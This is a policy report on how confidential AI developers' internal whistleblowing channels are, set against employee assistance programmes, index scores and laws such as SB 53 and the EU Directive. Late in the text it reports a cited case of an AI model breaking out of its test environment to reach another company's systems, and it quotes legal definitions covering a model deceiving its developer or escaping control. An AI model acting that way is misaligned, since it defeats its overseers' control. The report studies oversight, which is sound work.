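Distrust seems to be much stronger in some workplaces. In *Deciding to Disclose a Mental Health Condition in Male Dominated Workplaces*, an Australian study whose focus groups included first responders, participants generally believed that EAP officers passed details of sessions to employers. Some reported getting help outside work to avoid disclosure. But in focus groups with Australian men in blue- and white-collar industries for *Exploring men's use of mental health support*, many did not know what EAP stood for. Those who did generally understood that the service was meant to be independent of the workplace.

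Opening Minds reports that 40% of Canadian workers do not know what an EAP is, and another 26% have heard of one but do not know what it covers. People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to what they do. When asked to choose between an EAP and extended health benefits for mental health support, 57% of Canadians picked the EAP, but only 10% of those with access said they would turn to it first.

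All this evidence shares a weakness when used to test whether confidentiality increases use. The interviews covered only non-users, and callers may have had the same fears. To show that fear of the employer keeps people from calling, researchers would have to find that it is more common among employees who don't call than among equally troubled colleagues who do.

### Do outside programmes attract more use?

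If separation from the employer matters a lot, third-party programmes should attract more callers than in-house ones, other things being equal. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend more third-party programmes to build trust, but they did not compare how much employees use each type.

Attridge (2024), in *EAP Evidence*, compared internal and external programmes by asking people in the industry what they valued. Of the 163 people who volunteered for the 2023 survey, about 47 (29%) worked in internal programmes and about 55 (34%) worked for outside vendors. Among internal staff, 62% rated face-to-face counselling at the worksite as highly important, and 55% said the same of video counselling. Among vendors' staff, the figures were 37% and 78%. These ratings do not show that either kind of programme attracts more employees, and respondents may simply value what they already provide.

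They do suggest why a raw comparison of use would mislead. An in-house programme often differs from a vendor's in visibility and convenience, as well as in who keeps the records. Employees may know the in-house counsellor from a training session and be able to walk in at lunchtime. In the OPM survey, the most common way to hear about the EAP was an email announcement, and only 32% of employees had learned of it that way, so a familiar counsellor could make a real difference to use.

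Differences in use between in-house and external counselling may not reflect differences in trust. If a company replaces its counselling office with a vendor and use falls from 8% to 6%, staff might trust the vendor more but call less because they no longer pass the counsellor's door. If use rises instead, the reason might be the vendor's night-time phone line. Employers also choose which arrangement to have. A hospital whose staff often see traumatic events may employ its own counsellors because it expects heavy demand, so its high use would be weak evidence of whether staff trust an in-house service.

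None of these studies isolates the effect of confidentiality. A better test would keep the counsellors, opening hours and publicity the same at every site and vary only how much the employer could learn about who called. The researchers would also have to check that staff had noticed the difference. Two-thirds of Canadian workers either do not know what an EAP is or cannot say what it covers, so a company could make its programme much more confidential and see no change in use because hardly anyone knew it had done so.

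## How confidential are the channels AI developers run for safety concerns?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff can report a safety concern without giving their names, but other people at the company will read what they write. Both companies have published enough of their rules for outsiders to see how a report gets from the employee to the decision maker. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less. Most of what outsiders know about their channels comes from the company surveys behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and its previous edition. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index grades AI companies on safety.

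### OpenAI's Integrity Line

Suppose the engineer who discovered the missing test works at OpenAI. OpenAI recommends discussing the concern with colleagues. If that doesn't work, or she feels uncomfortable doing it, she can go to the Compliance team or report by voice or in writing through the Integrity Line. The line runs on an outside provider's website, but the Compliance team manages it and reads what she sends.

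After an employee reports through the line, Compliance may send her questions through it or ask her to meet, and she can refuse. OpenAI promises that it cannot access identifying metadata from the line, such as a network address, but this promise doesn't cover the company's own equipment. One of the policy's links to the line is an internal company shortcut. If she clicked it on a work laptop, the request would probably pass through OpenAI's systems before reaching the provider. She would be safer going straight to the provider's site on her own phone.

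OpenAI's advice to talk to colleagues first also makes anonymity harder to keep. If the engineer complains about the missing test at a launch meeting and an anonymous report about it arrives a week later, her colleagues will suspect her. OpenAI asks contractors to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency, so a second company learns of the report and probably who made it.

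If the engineer gives her name, her protection depends on where she works. In EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, an appendix to the policy requires her explicit consent before anyone beyond authorised staff learns her identity or details that could reveal it. OpenAI can disclose these without her consent if the law requires it, but will warn her first if it legally can. An engineer in San Francisco gets just the general promise that OpenAI will share names only with people who need to know. OpenAI may ask for her consent too, but it has not committed to doing so. In South Korea, the company may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment, though it promises to keep the name confidential.

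### What happens to a safety concern at OpenAI?

OpenAI handles safety concerns separately from misconduct, and promises less to the people who raise them.

| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Target of two business days | No stated deadline |
| Who takes the case | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
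| What they do | Gather documents, interview those involved, decide whether anyone broke a law or policy | Check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information |
| Update to the reporter | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No stated deadline, but Compliance tells an anonymous reporter when the review ends |
| Follow-up | Possible check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing, for certain kinds of case | None stated |

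Under the policy, the safety review is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance may conclude that the appropriate people have already made, or are making, a business or policy decision on the matter. It could therefore close the engineer's case without anyone deciding whether the model is safe. OpenAI also warns that it may not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction, because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

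The engineer may not know which path her report will take. OpenAI lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Her report looks like a safety concern if her team forgot the test, but if her manager knowingly skipped it, the report looks like misconduct and the deadlines apply. She might not know which happened, and finding out is a large part of an investigation's purpose.

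A formal investigation, however, makes the report less confidential. The investigator interviews the people involved, discusses the findings with partners such as HR, and reports to a manager who helps decide the outcome. By then several people know what the engineer reported, and some of them can probably guess who reported it. The safety review may involve fewer people, but they still need to understand the technical problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards, with procedures that hide details of the case where necessary, but an expert may need those details to judge whether the missing test was important.

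The January 2026 policy was still the current one when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June.

### Anthropic's reporting tool

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The anonymous reporting tool is NAVEX, an outside platform, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies. Such platforms usually give reporters a random password, which lets them log in again and answer questions without giving their name.

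Under Anthropic's policy, a case manager employed by Anthropic opens the report, and it goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer or another named leader. NAVEX does not judge it. According to AIWI, under the December version of the policy, reports about the officer's behaviour went to the company's president.

This arrangement leaves a conflict of interest. If the engineer worked at Anthropic, her report might concern a release that the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved. She would have to decide whether that made it a report about the officer, and sending it elsewhere would mean accusing a senior executive. The board gets a quarterly update, but it could arrive almost three months after her report, and the company may have released another model by then.

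Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. It says the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. These conversations do not count as reports, so an employee who is unsure whether the framework covers what she has seen can ask before she starts a case. This is perhaps the nearest thing at an AI developer to a first call to an EAP. But the colleague she asks will know her name and her concern, and Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside the tool. If she later files an anonymous report about the same problem, that colleague could easily guess who wrote it.

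The anonymous tool also has a narrow purpose. Anthropic lists three main channels for safety concerns on its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices that it updated in July 2026. Staff can use an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel specifically for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If an employee thinks the company followed that policy and still released a dangerous model, the concern does not obviously fit the anonymous channel.

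Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it has another internal policy, which broadly covers breaches of law, company policies and company standards. For the previous edition, it told the institute that its whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns even when they involved no breach of a specific rule, and allowed anonymous reports with technical protections. Staff can presumably read that policy, but outsiders can't check who receives a report or how many people see it.

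The February revision aligned the reporting rules with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. By July, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy, so staff have to keep track of which broken commitments they can still report.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists channels for raising concerns, forbids retaliation, and covers contractors as well as employees. In its late-2025 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said it allowed anonymous reports with specific technical measures to protect reporters, such as a hotline or an encrypted system. It did not choose the option that also promised confidentiality to people who give their names. It made stronger claims about timing than any other company that answered, saying it would acknowledge a report within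 seven days, give an update within 30 and provide an outcome within 90. If the company misses these deadlines, the reporter may go to its leadership or to a regulator. These terms would be much better for a worried engineer than OpenAI's safety review, but nobody outside Google can read the policy to confirm them.

Meta shares its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy only with its own personnel, although its code of conduct summarises the reporting channels. Its hotline uses the same outside web domain as OpenAI's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta is developing a protocol for reports that it has broken its AI safety framework or that its AI poses a catastrophic danger. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but every report will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer would therefore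 receive even reports about their own decisions. The institute's reviewers thought that Meta undermined its written protections by holding a former director to a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company.

xAI described a much thinner system in late 2025. Staff could report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a public authority, and xAI did not list any outside third party. It told the Future of Life Institute that it allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. An anonymous reporter at xAI would therefore have to trust colleagues not to look for her. The company set no deadlines, and of the situations the survey listed, it protected external disclosure only to a competent regulator.

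The index does not cover Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute mentions it only as an example, alongside Volkswagen and Siemens, of a large company that is unusually open about its internal whistleblowing system. The institute says such companies publish annual statistics on their systems. These statistics could show whether staff use a channel, but not who would read a report about a dangerous model.

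### What do the index scores measure?

For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, grouped under five headings. One item is whether an outside whistleblowing service operates a reporting channel. The table compares the scores with the institute's scores from late 2025.

| Company | Overall, late 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Outsourced channel, late 2025 | Outsourced channel, July 2026 |
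|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 10 | 10 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.5 | Not graded | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic almost certainly scored 0 in late 2025 because the Future of Life Institute had no information about whether it used an outside platform. The institute gives 0 when it has no information on an item, and it released that edition at the start of December, just before Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic had answered the survey but seems to have left blank the question about who could receive reports. The institute's list of what the company did disclose includes who was covered, how it protected confidentiality, and its rules on external reporting and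 retaliation, but doesn't mention an outside provider. Neither does Anthropic's Transparency Hub, even in the July 2026 version. The score rose to 10 once the policy was public, though Anthropic may well have been using an outside platform already.

Scoring 10 instead of 0 on the outsourced channel would have moved Anthropic from third to first in the late 2025 ranking. The overall score is the average of the five headings, and the outsourced channel is one of eight items under the first heading, so the change would have added a quarter of a point and brought Anthropic's score to about 5.0.

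Meta's rise has a similar explanation. According to Fortune (2025), it was the only one of five American companies that did not answer the survey in late 2025. It answered in 2026, and its score more than doubled. Some of the increase may come from new rules, such as the planned protocol for AI risks, but much of it probably comes from Meta telling the institute about rules it already had.

Google DeepMind's score of 0 for an outsourced channel in both editions is harder to explain, because the company told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report to an external or independent third party. The institute may distinguish between an outsider who receives reports and an outside firm that runs the company's own channel.

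Other scores are hard to reconcile with the documents. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy promises it and the company had scored 10 before. Correcting this would put OpenAI roughly level with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI also scored 10 both for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months, but it states those deadlines only for misconduct. Google DeepMind's confidentiality score rose from 2 to 8 in an edition for which the company reported no changes to its policy. I would not put much weight on a difference of a few tenths between the top three.

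The institute's label for the outsourced-channel item, "Ombudsperson Channel", is also misleading. An ombuds is a neutral person who hears staff in confidence, explains their options and keeps no formal case for the employer. A web form that delivers reports to the compliance department does none of this. The survey offered "ombudsperson" as a possible recipient of reports, but no company's published answer included it in either edition.

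Every company scored zero for its policy on how long it keeps reports and when it deletes them. OPM, by contrast, sets a time for destroying its counselling records. An AI engineer who reports a concern today can't tell from the published rules whether a future manager will be able to find the report in ten years.

### What AIWI criticised and what the companies changed

In July 2025, AIWI began campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company, which The Information does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI had already published a three-page policy in October 2024. AIWI reviewed it with outside whistleblowing specialists and sent OpenAI the findings.

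AIWI's main objection in the review was that OpenAI's lawyers had too large a role, since their primary duty is to protect the company and they might handle a report that could embarrass it. AIWI also objected that employees could not tell what would trigger an independent investigation, who could see a reporter's identity, or whether they would hear back.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) concludes that the new 13-page version wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI gave Compliance the central role, created the separate category for AI safety concerns and introduced deadlines. Not all of this can be credited to AIWI, because OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the findings. AIWI seems to me too generous about the deadlines. It welcomes them as a remedy for people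 who report concerns and hear nothing back, but doesn't mention that they appear only in the procedure for misconduct.

AIWI still found important gaps. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and senior executives. It offers no appeal to someone who disagrees with the result, and no direct route to the board's safety committee. It also does not promise the monthly updates on an investigation that California law requires in some cases. AIWI also criticised OpenAI for putting the consent rule only in the EU appendix, which leaves staff elsewhere unsure whether anyone will ask before passing on their names. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks for confidentiality.

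OpenAI has not ruled out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report, according to AIWI. If an engineer reported a concern, lost her job and sued, confidentiality might protect the company against her by letting it withhold emails in which its lawyers discussed her report.

AIWI published only its first thoughts on Anthropic's December 2025 policy. It called the policy partial because it covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, leaving other misconduct to rules that Anthropic had not published. AIWI also asked how far the protection extended to research partners, and why Anthropic regarded internal reports as legally protected. Anthropic later confirmed to the Future of Life Institute that it has a broader policy, but still hasn't published it.

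AIWI praised Anthropic for being the first leading AI developer to commit publicly to monitoring its own reporting system, through internal and external reviews. Anthropic has not said what it will measure. It could publish the number of reports and the share made anonymously, which would roughly indicate whether staff trust the company with their names. Without similar figures from OpenAI, nobody can test AIWI's prediction that well-informed employees may avoid OpenAI's channel, particularly for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks.

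### How do these channels compare with an EAP?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all use outside vendors, as do most employers with an EAP, but the vendors do different jobs. An EAP vendor supplies the counsellor, while a reporting vendor supplies only a way to send messages, which company staff then open. An outside reporting platform can hide the engineer's name from OpenAI or Anthropic, but not her account of the missing test. An outsourced channel can score 10 even if the company's own executives read every report.

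The anonymous channels are more private than an EAP in one respect, because an engineer can use them without giving her name to anyone. She can also describe the model in full, whereas telling a counsellor the same details could get her into trouble. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets outside the company, except in legally protected disclosures.

The table applies to an employee who uses the most private option their company has publicly described. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published too little for a similar comparison.

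| What the firewall may hide | EAP run by an outside vendor | OpenAI's Integrity Line, used anonymously | Anthropic's outside tool, used anonymously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made contact | The vendor knows, but the employer normally does not | Hidden from OpenAI, unless the content gives her away | Hidden from Anthropic, unless the content gives her away |
| That anyone made contact at all | The employer normally sees only totals | Compliance knows, as does anyone it consults | The case manager and a senior leader know, and the board gets quarterly updates |
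| What the person said | Stays with the vendor, apart from exceptions such as danger or a court order | Compliance reads it and may pass it to experts, senior leaders or a board committee | The case manager reads it, then the Responsible Scaling Officer or another named leader |
| Technical traces | The vendor holds its own records, but a work device may show that the employee visited its site | OpenAI says it cannot access identifying metadata from the line, but a work device may still keep a record | Anthropic promises anonymity inside the tool, but a work device may still keep a record |

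## What does the law require of AI developers' reporting channels?

California requires the largest AI developers to give some of their staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, but it lets the companies decide who reads the reports. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union has stricter rules on protecting a whistleblower's name. The US Congress has considered several proposals to protect AI whistleblowers, but the main one has not become law.

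### Who gets a channel under SB 53?

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against certain staff for reporting dangers, or use contracts to stop those staff from reporting them. Only large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

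Outsiders can't easily tell which companies meet this test. On 26 January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies governed by the Californian and European rules. The two probably differ because most developers don't publish how much computing power they use. LawAI's count is almost certainly too low by now.

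The company only has to open the channel to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a death caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI thinks a court could read "covered employees" broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. The term excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Late amendments narrowed who was eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

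A narrow reading would also make the channel less anonymous. If only 40 employees may use it, the company knows that every report came from one of them. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't limit the anonymous line to particular staff.

### What can they report?

A covered employee can use the channel to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

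LawAI criticises almost every part of this definition. If an engineer expects a model to cause 49 deaths, that doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, and hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may not count either. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, whatever its size. Engineers can rarely estimate the harm from a new model this precisely, so LawAI worries that the threshold will put people off reporting.

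Covered employees can also report that the company has broken SB 53 itself. This is much more useful to the engineer who discovered the missing test, because she doesn't have to show that anyone might die. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework required the test, skipping it broke state law, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

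Employees who are not "covered employees" would still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority to investigate it. It is less clear whether the company would have to let them use the anonymous channel.

### Who reads the report?

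SB 53 requires only a "reasonable internal process" for reporting. It does not define "reasonable" or require the channel to be independent of management. LawAI points out that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law also sets no rules on confidentiality inside the company, and does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report.

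The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

The quarterly rule makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a report, but it also means more people read it. Suppose the engineer writes that her team skipped the test, without knowing that a vice president had approved this. Because she hasn't accused him of anything, he can read her account if he is an officer of the company. SB 53 doesn't require the company to first remove details that might identify her.

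She could instead report to the Attorney General through a state hotline. LawAI objects that SB 53 doesn't guarantee confidentiality there either, but the older law that set up the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The Attorney General may pass reports from covered employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the rule doesn't list the risk to the reporter.

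From January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about these disclosures. Like the aggregate report that an EAP sends to an employer, it could reveal who spoke up if there are only a few cases. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, but SB 53 sets no minimum number of cases for the report.

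### What if the company retaliates?

If the company fires the engineer, SB 53 makes her case easier to win than an ordinary employment claim. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she reported anonymously, she may struggle to prove that the company knew the report was hers.

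A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding, it must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

LawAI puts the government fine for breaking California's whistleblower protections at up to $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The $1 million penalty covers false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and a company's failure to follow its framework. It does not directly cover failure to provide an anonymous reporting channel, though it might apply if the company had promised one in its framework.

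SB 53 also lets an employee use the channel with only a good-faith belief that something is wrong, but protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. An engineer with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, have her name leak, and have no claim under SB 53 if her employer retaliated.

### How does European law protect the reporter's name?

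The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019) makes confidentiality a legal duty. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and follow the consent rule that OpenAI sets out in its EU appendix. The rule protects identifying details as well as names, with exceptions for official investigations and court proceedings. Member states must have penalties for breaking the duty.

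This would restrict what an investigator could do with the engineer's report. If only three people attended the meeting where her team dropped the test, leaving out her name would not be enough to let the investigator forward her description of the meeting to her manager. But the authorised staff may work for the company, so her employer can still know who she is.

The Directive lets a company have an outside party run its channel, such as a reporting platform, a law firm or a trade union, if that party meets the same requirements. An impartial person or department must follow up on reports, which is more than SB 53 requires. This can be the company's own compliance office. The person reporting must receive an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. Each country decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later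 identified still qualifies for protection.

Since August 2026, the Directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Kodama and Chen explain that the Directive protects employees whose contracts are under EU law, so it would help an engineer in Dublin but not her colleague in San Francisco.

Reporters can also bypass the company and go to the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the Act. Its online tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning the reporter's name. The tool runs on an outside vendor's platform, but officials read the reports. The engineer's employer would not receive her account unless the office raised it with the company.

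OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta has declined. Signatories promise to maintain channels for raising concerns and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. That promise applies even if no law has been broken, and the risks include harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

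### What would the federal proposals change?

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI workers across the country, but it has not become law. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker Legisletter, showed no further action by June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

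In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A House draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has its own section on retaliation.

Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees, and independent contractors, who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties. It would cover reports to a supervisor as well as to Congress or a regulator. Someone who lost their job for reporting could get it back, with double the pay they had missed. But the bill wouldn't require any company to set up a reporting channel or keep a whistleblower's name confidential.

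The most detailed criticism comes from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill but want it amended, in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Their most serious objection is that it protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". The engineer would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could argue that she had no protection because it had held a meeting about her concern.

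Gitau and colleagues also object that the federal bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law. Skipping a test that SB 53 made compulsory would not count as a breach under the bill, so an engineer who reported it would have to show a danger instead. Researchers at outside organisations that test a developer's models may have no protection, because they don't work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues want explicit compensation for lost shares, and protection for foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer. They would also copy a Californian rule that presumes retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report.

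These criticisms come from a small group. Abra Ganz and Karl Koch co-wrote both analyses, and Koch runs AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protections. Their objection to the "appropriately respond" wording still seems sound, because that wording makes an employee's protection depend on a judgement she cannot confidently make before she reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will probably change little for staff who report safety concerns. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and a deadline of 72 hours, rather than 15 days, for companies to report incidents. It does not appear to include SB 53's rules on anonymous channels and retaliation, so staff in New York will have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI considers that law broader than California's, because it covers contractors and protects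 reports of serious danger even if the company has broken no law. However, New York's general law does not give anyone a right to an anonymous channel.

### Concerns that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, but many of the most serious AI risks don't involve one. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

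SB 53 narrows this gap by making it a violation for a company to break its own framework. How much this helps depends on the framework's wording. If the framework requires only a strong argument that the risk is contained, as Anthropic's now does for future models, an employee who finds the argument weak may have no breach to report. She would instead have to show a catastrophic risk and be a covered employee. A company can therefore reduce what its staff may safely report by making its commitments vaguer, even if it doesn't intend to.

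The Whistleblower Directive is similarly limited to concerns that relate to EU rules. It covers conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules as well as outright breaches, so it may cover some disputed judgements about safety.

### Reports that stay inside the company

An employee can also lose protection by reporting only to the company. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior management about suspected breaches of securities law, but had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, when the company fired him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, did not protect him from retaliation, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

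The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect some internal reports, mainly at publicly traded companies. But it gives employees much less time to complain and does not offer double back pay.

The ruling would matter to an AI engineer only if her concern was also a securities matter, for example if the company had told investors that it ran the missing test. SB 53, California's general law and Grassley's bill all protect internal reports. Still, an engineer who might have a claim under Dodd-Frank has good reason to go to the SEC as well as the company's channel, or to go to the SEC first. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that protection for internal reports matters a great deal, though it doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than reporting externally,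 since most employees probably tell their employer first.

### Are these duties as strong as an EAP's?

American employers generally don't have to offer an EAP, but if they do, health privacy law and professional rules strictly limit what the counselling service can tell them. SB 53, by contrast, requires a reporting channel but barely regulates what happens to the information inside the company.

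| | SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | US rules on counselling EAPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the employer offer the service? | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | Yes, with 50 or more workers | Usually not |
| Can the user stay anonymous? | Yes | Depends on the country | Rarely, since the counsellor normally knows the name |
| Who at the company may learn the name? | No specific limit | Authorised staff, or others with explicit consent | Normally nobody, unless the employee signs a release |
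| May the company try to find out? | No explicit ban | Unauthorised staff may not have access | Washington State forbids it, but most rules bind only the provider |
| Who handles the case? | Anyone, if the process is "reasonable" | An impartial person or department, possibly in-house | Usually a licensed counsellor |

The Directive comes closest to an EAP's confidentiality, because it protects identifying details as well as names and binds both the company and any outside firm that runs the channel. SB 53 relies much more on anonymity, which works well if the engineer's report contains no clues to who she is. But if the company guesses her name, the law does little to stop the name from spreading among its managers. Case managers at AI developers also don't hold a professional licence that they could lose for leaking it, as counsellors do.

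Neither SB 53 nor the Directive prevents a developer from going further. It could hire an outside firm to receive reports, under a contract that forbids the firm from passing on names and the company from asking for them. Washington State law already imposes a similar ban on employers and EAPs, but an AI developer would have to adopt one voluntarily.

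## What keeps AI lab staff from raising concerns?

Some AI staff keep quiet because they fear the company will identify them, and a reporting channel separate from the employer could reduce that fear. Others think a report would achieve nothing, don't know where to send one, or doubt their own judgement. Separation would do little for them, and if it made reports harder to act on, reporting could seem even more pointless.

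| Barrier | Could a firewall lower it? |
|---|---|
| Being identified | Yes, unless the content of the report gives the person away |
| Subtle career harm, such as worse assignments | Yes, while managers cannot guess who reported |
| Blacklisting by other AI companies | Yes, on the same condition |
| Belief that nothing will change | No, and it could make this worse |
| Not knowing the channel | No |
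| Doubt whether the concern is sound | Not by itself, though a confidential adviser could help |
| Loyalty to the company or colleagues | Mostly not |
| Restrictive contracts | No |

Nobody appears to have published figures on how common each barrier is at AI companies. AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey that asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up. AIWI was still recruiting in June 2026 and does not seem to have released results. Any results will come from people who chose to take part and could skip any question, including the one about where they work. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet it plans to screen out impostors partly by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. A case manager has a similar problem with an anonymous report, because knowing less about the sender makes it harder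 to tell whether the report is genuine.

For now, the evidence comes from AIWI's conversations with insiders, press reports, and a study of whistleblowers who mostly worked in other industries.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press coverage to fill in 58 items of information, including what had made the whistleblower hesitate.

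| What made them hesitate | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Fear of retaliation was present in 13 of the 18 cases where this could be clearly determined (72%), and doubt that anyone would act was present in 12 of 17 (71%). If AI staff are similar, separation from the employer could remove all fear of retaliation and still leave the equally common doubt that anyone would act. Separation might also protect the social standing of staff who speak up, because their colleagues wouldn't know whom to shun.

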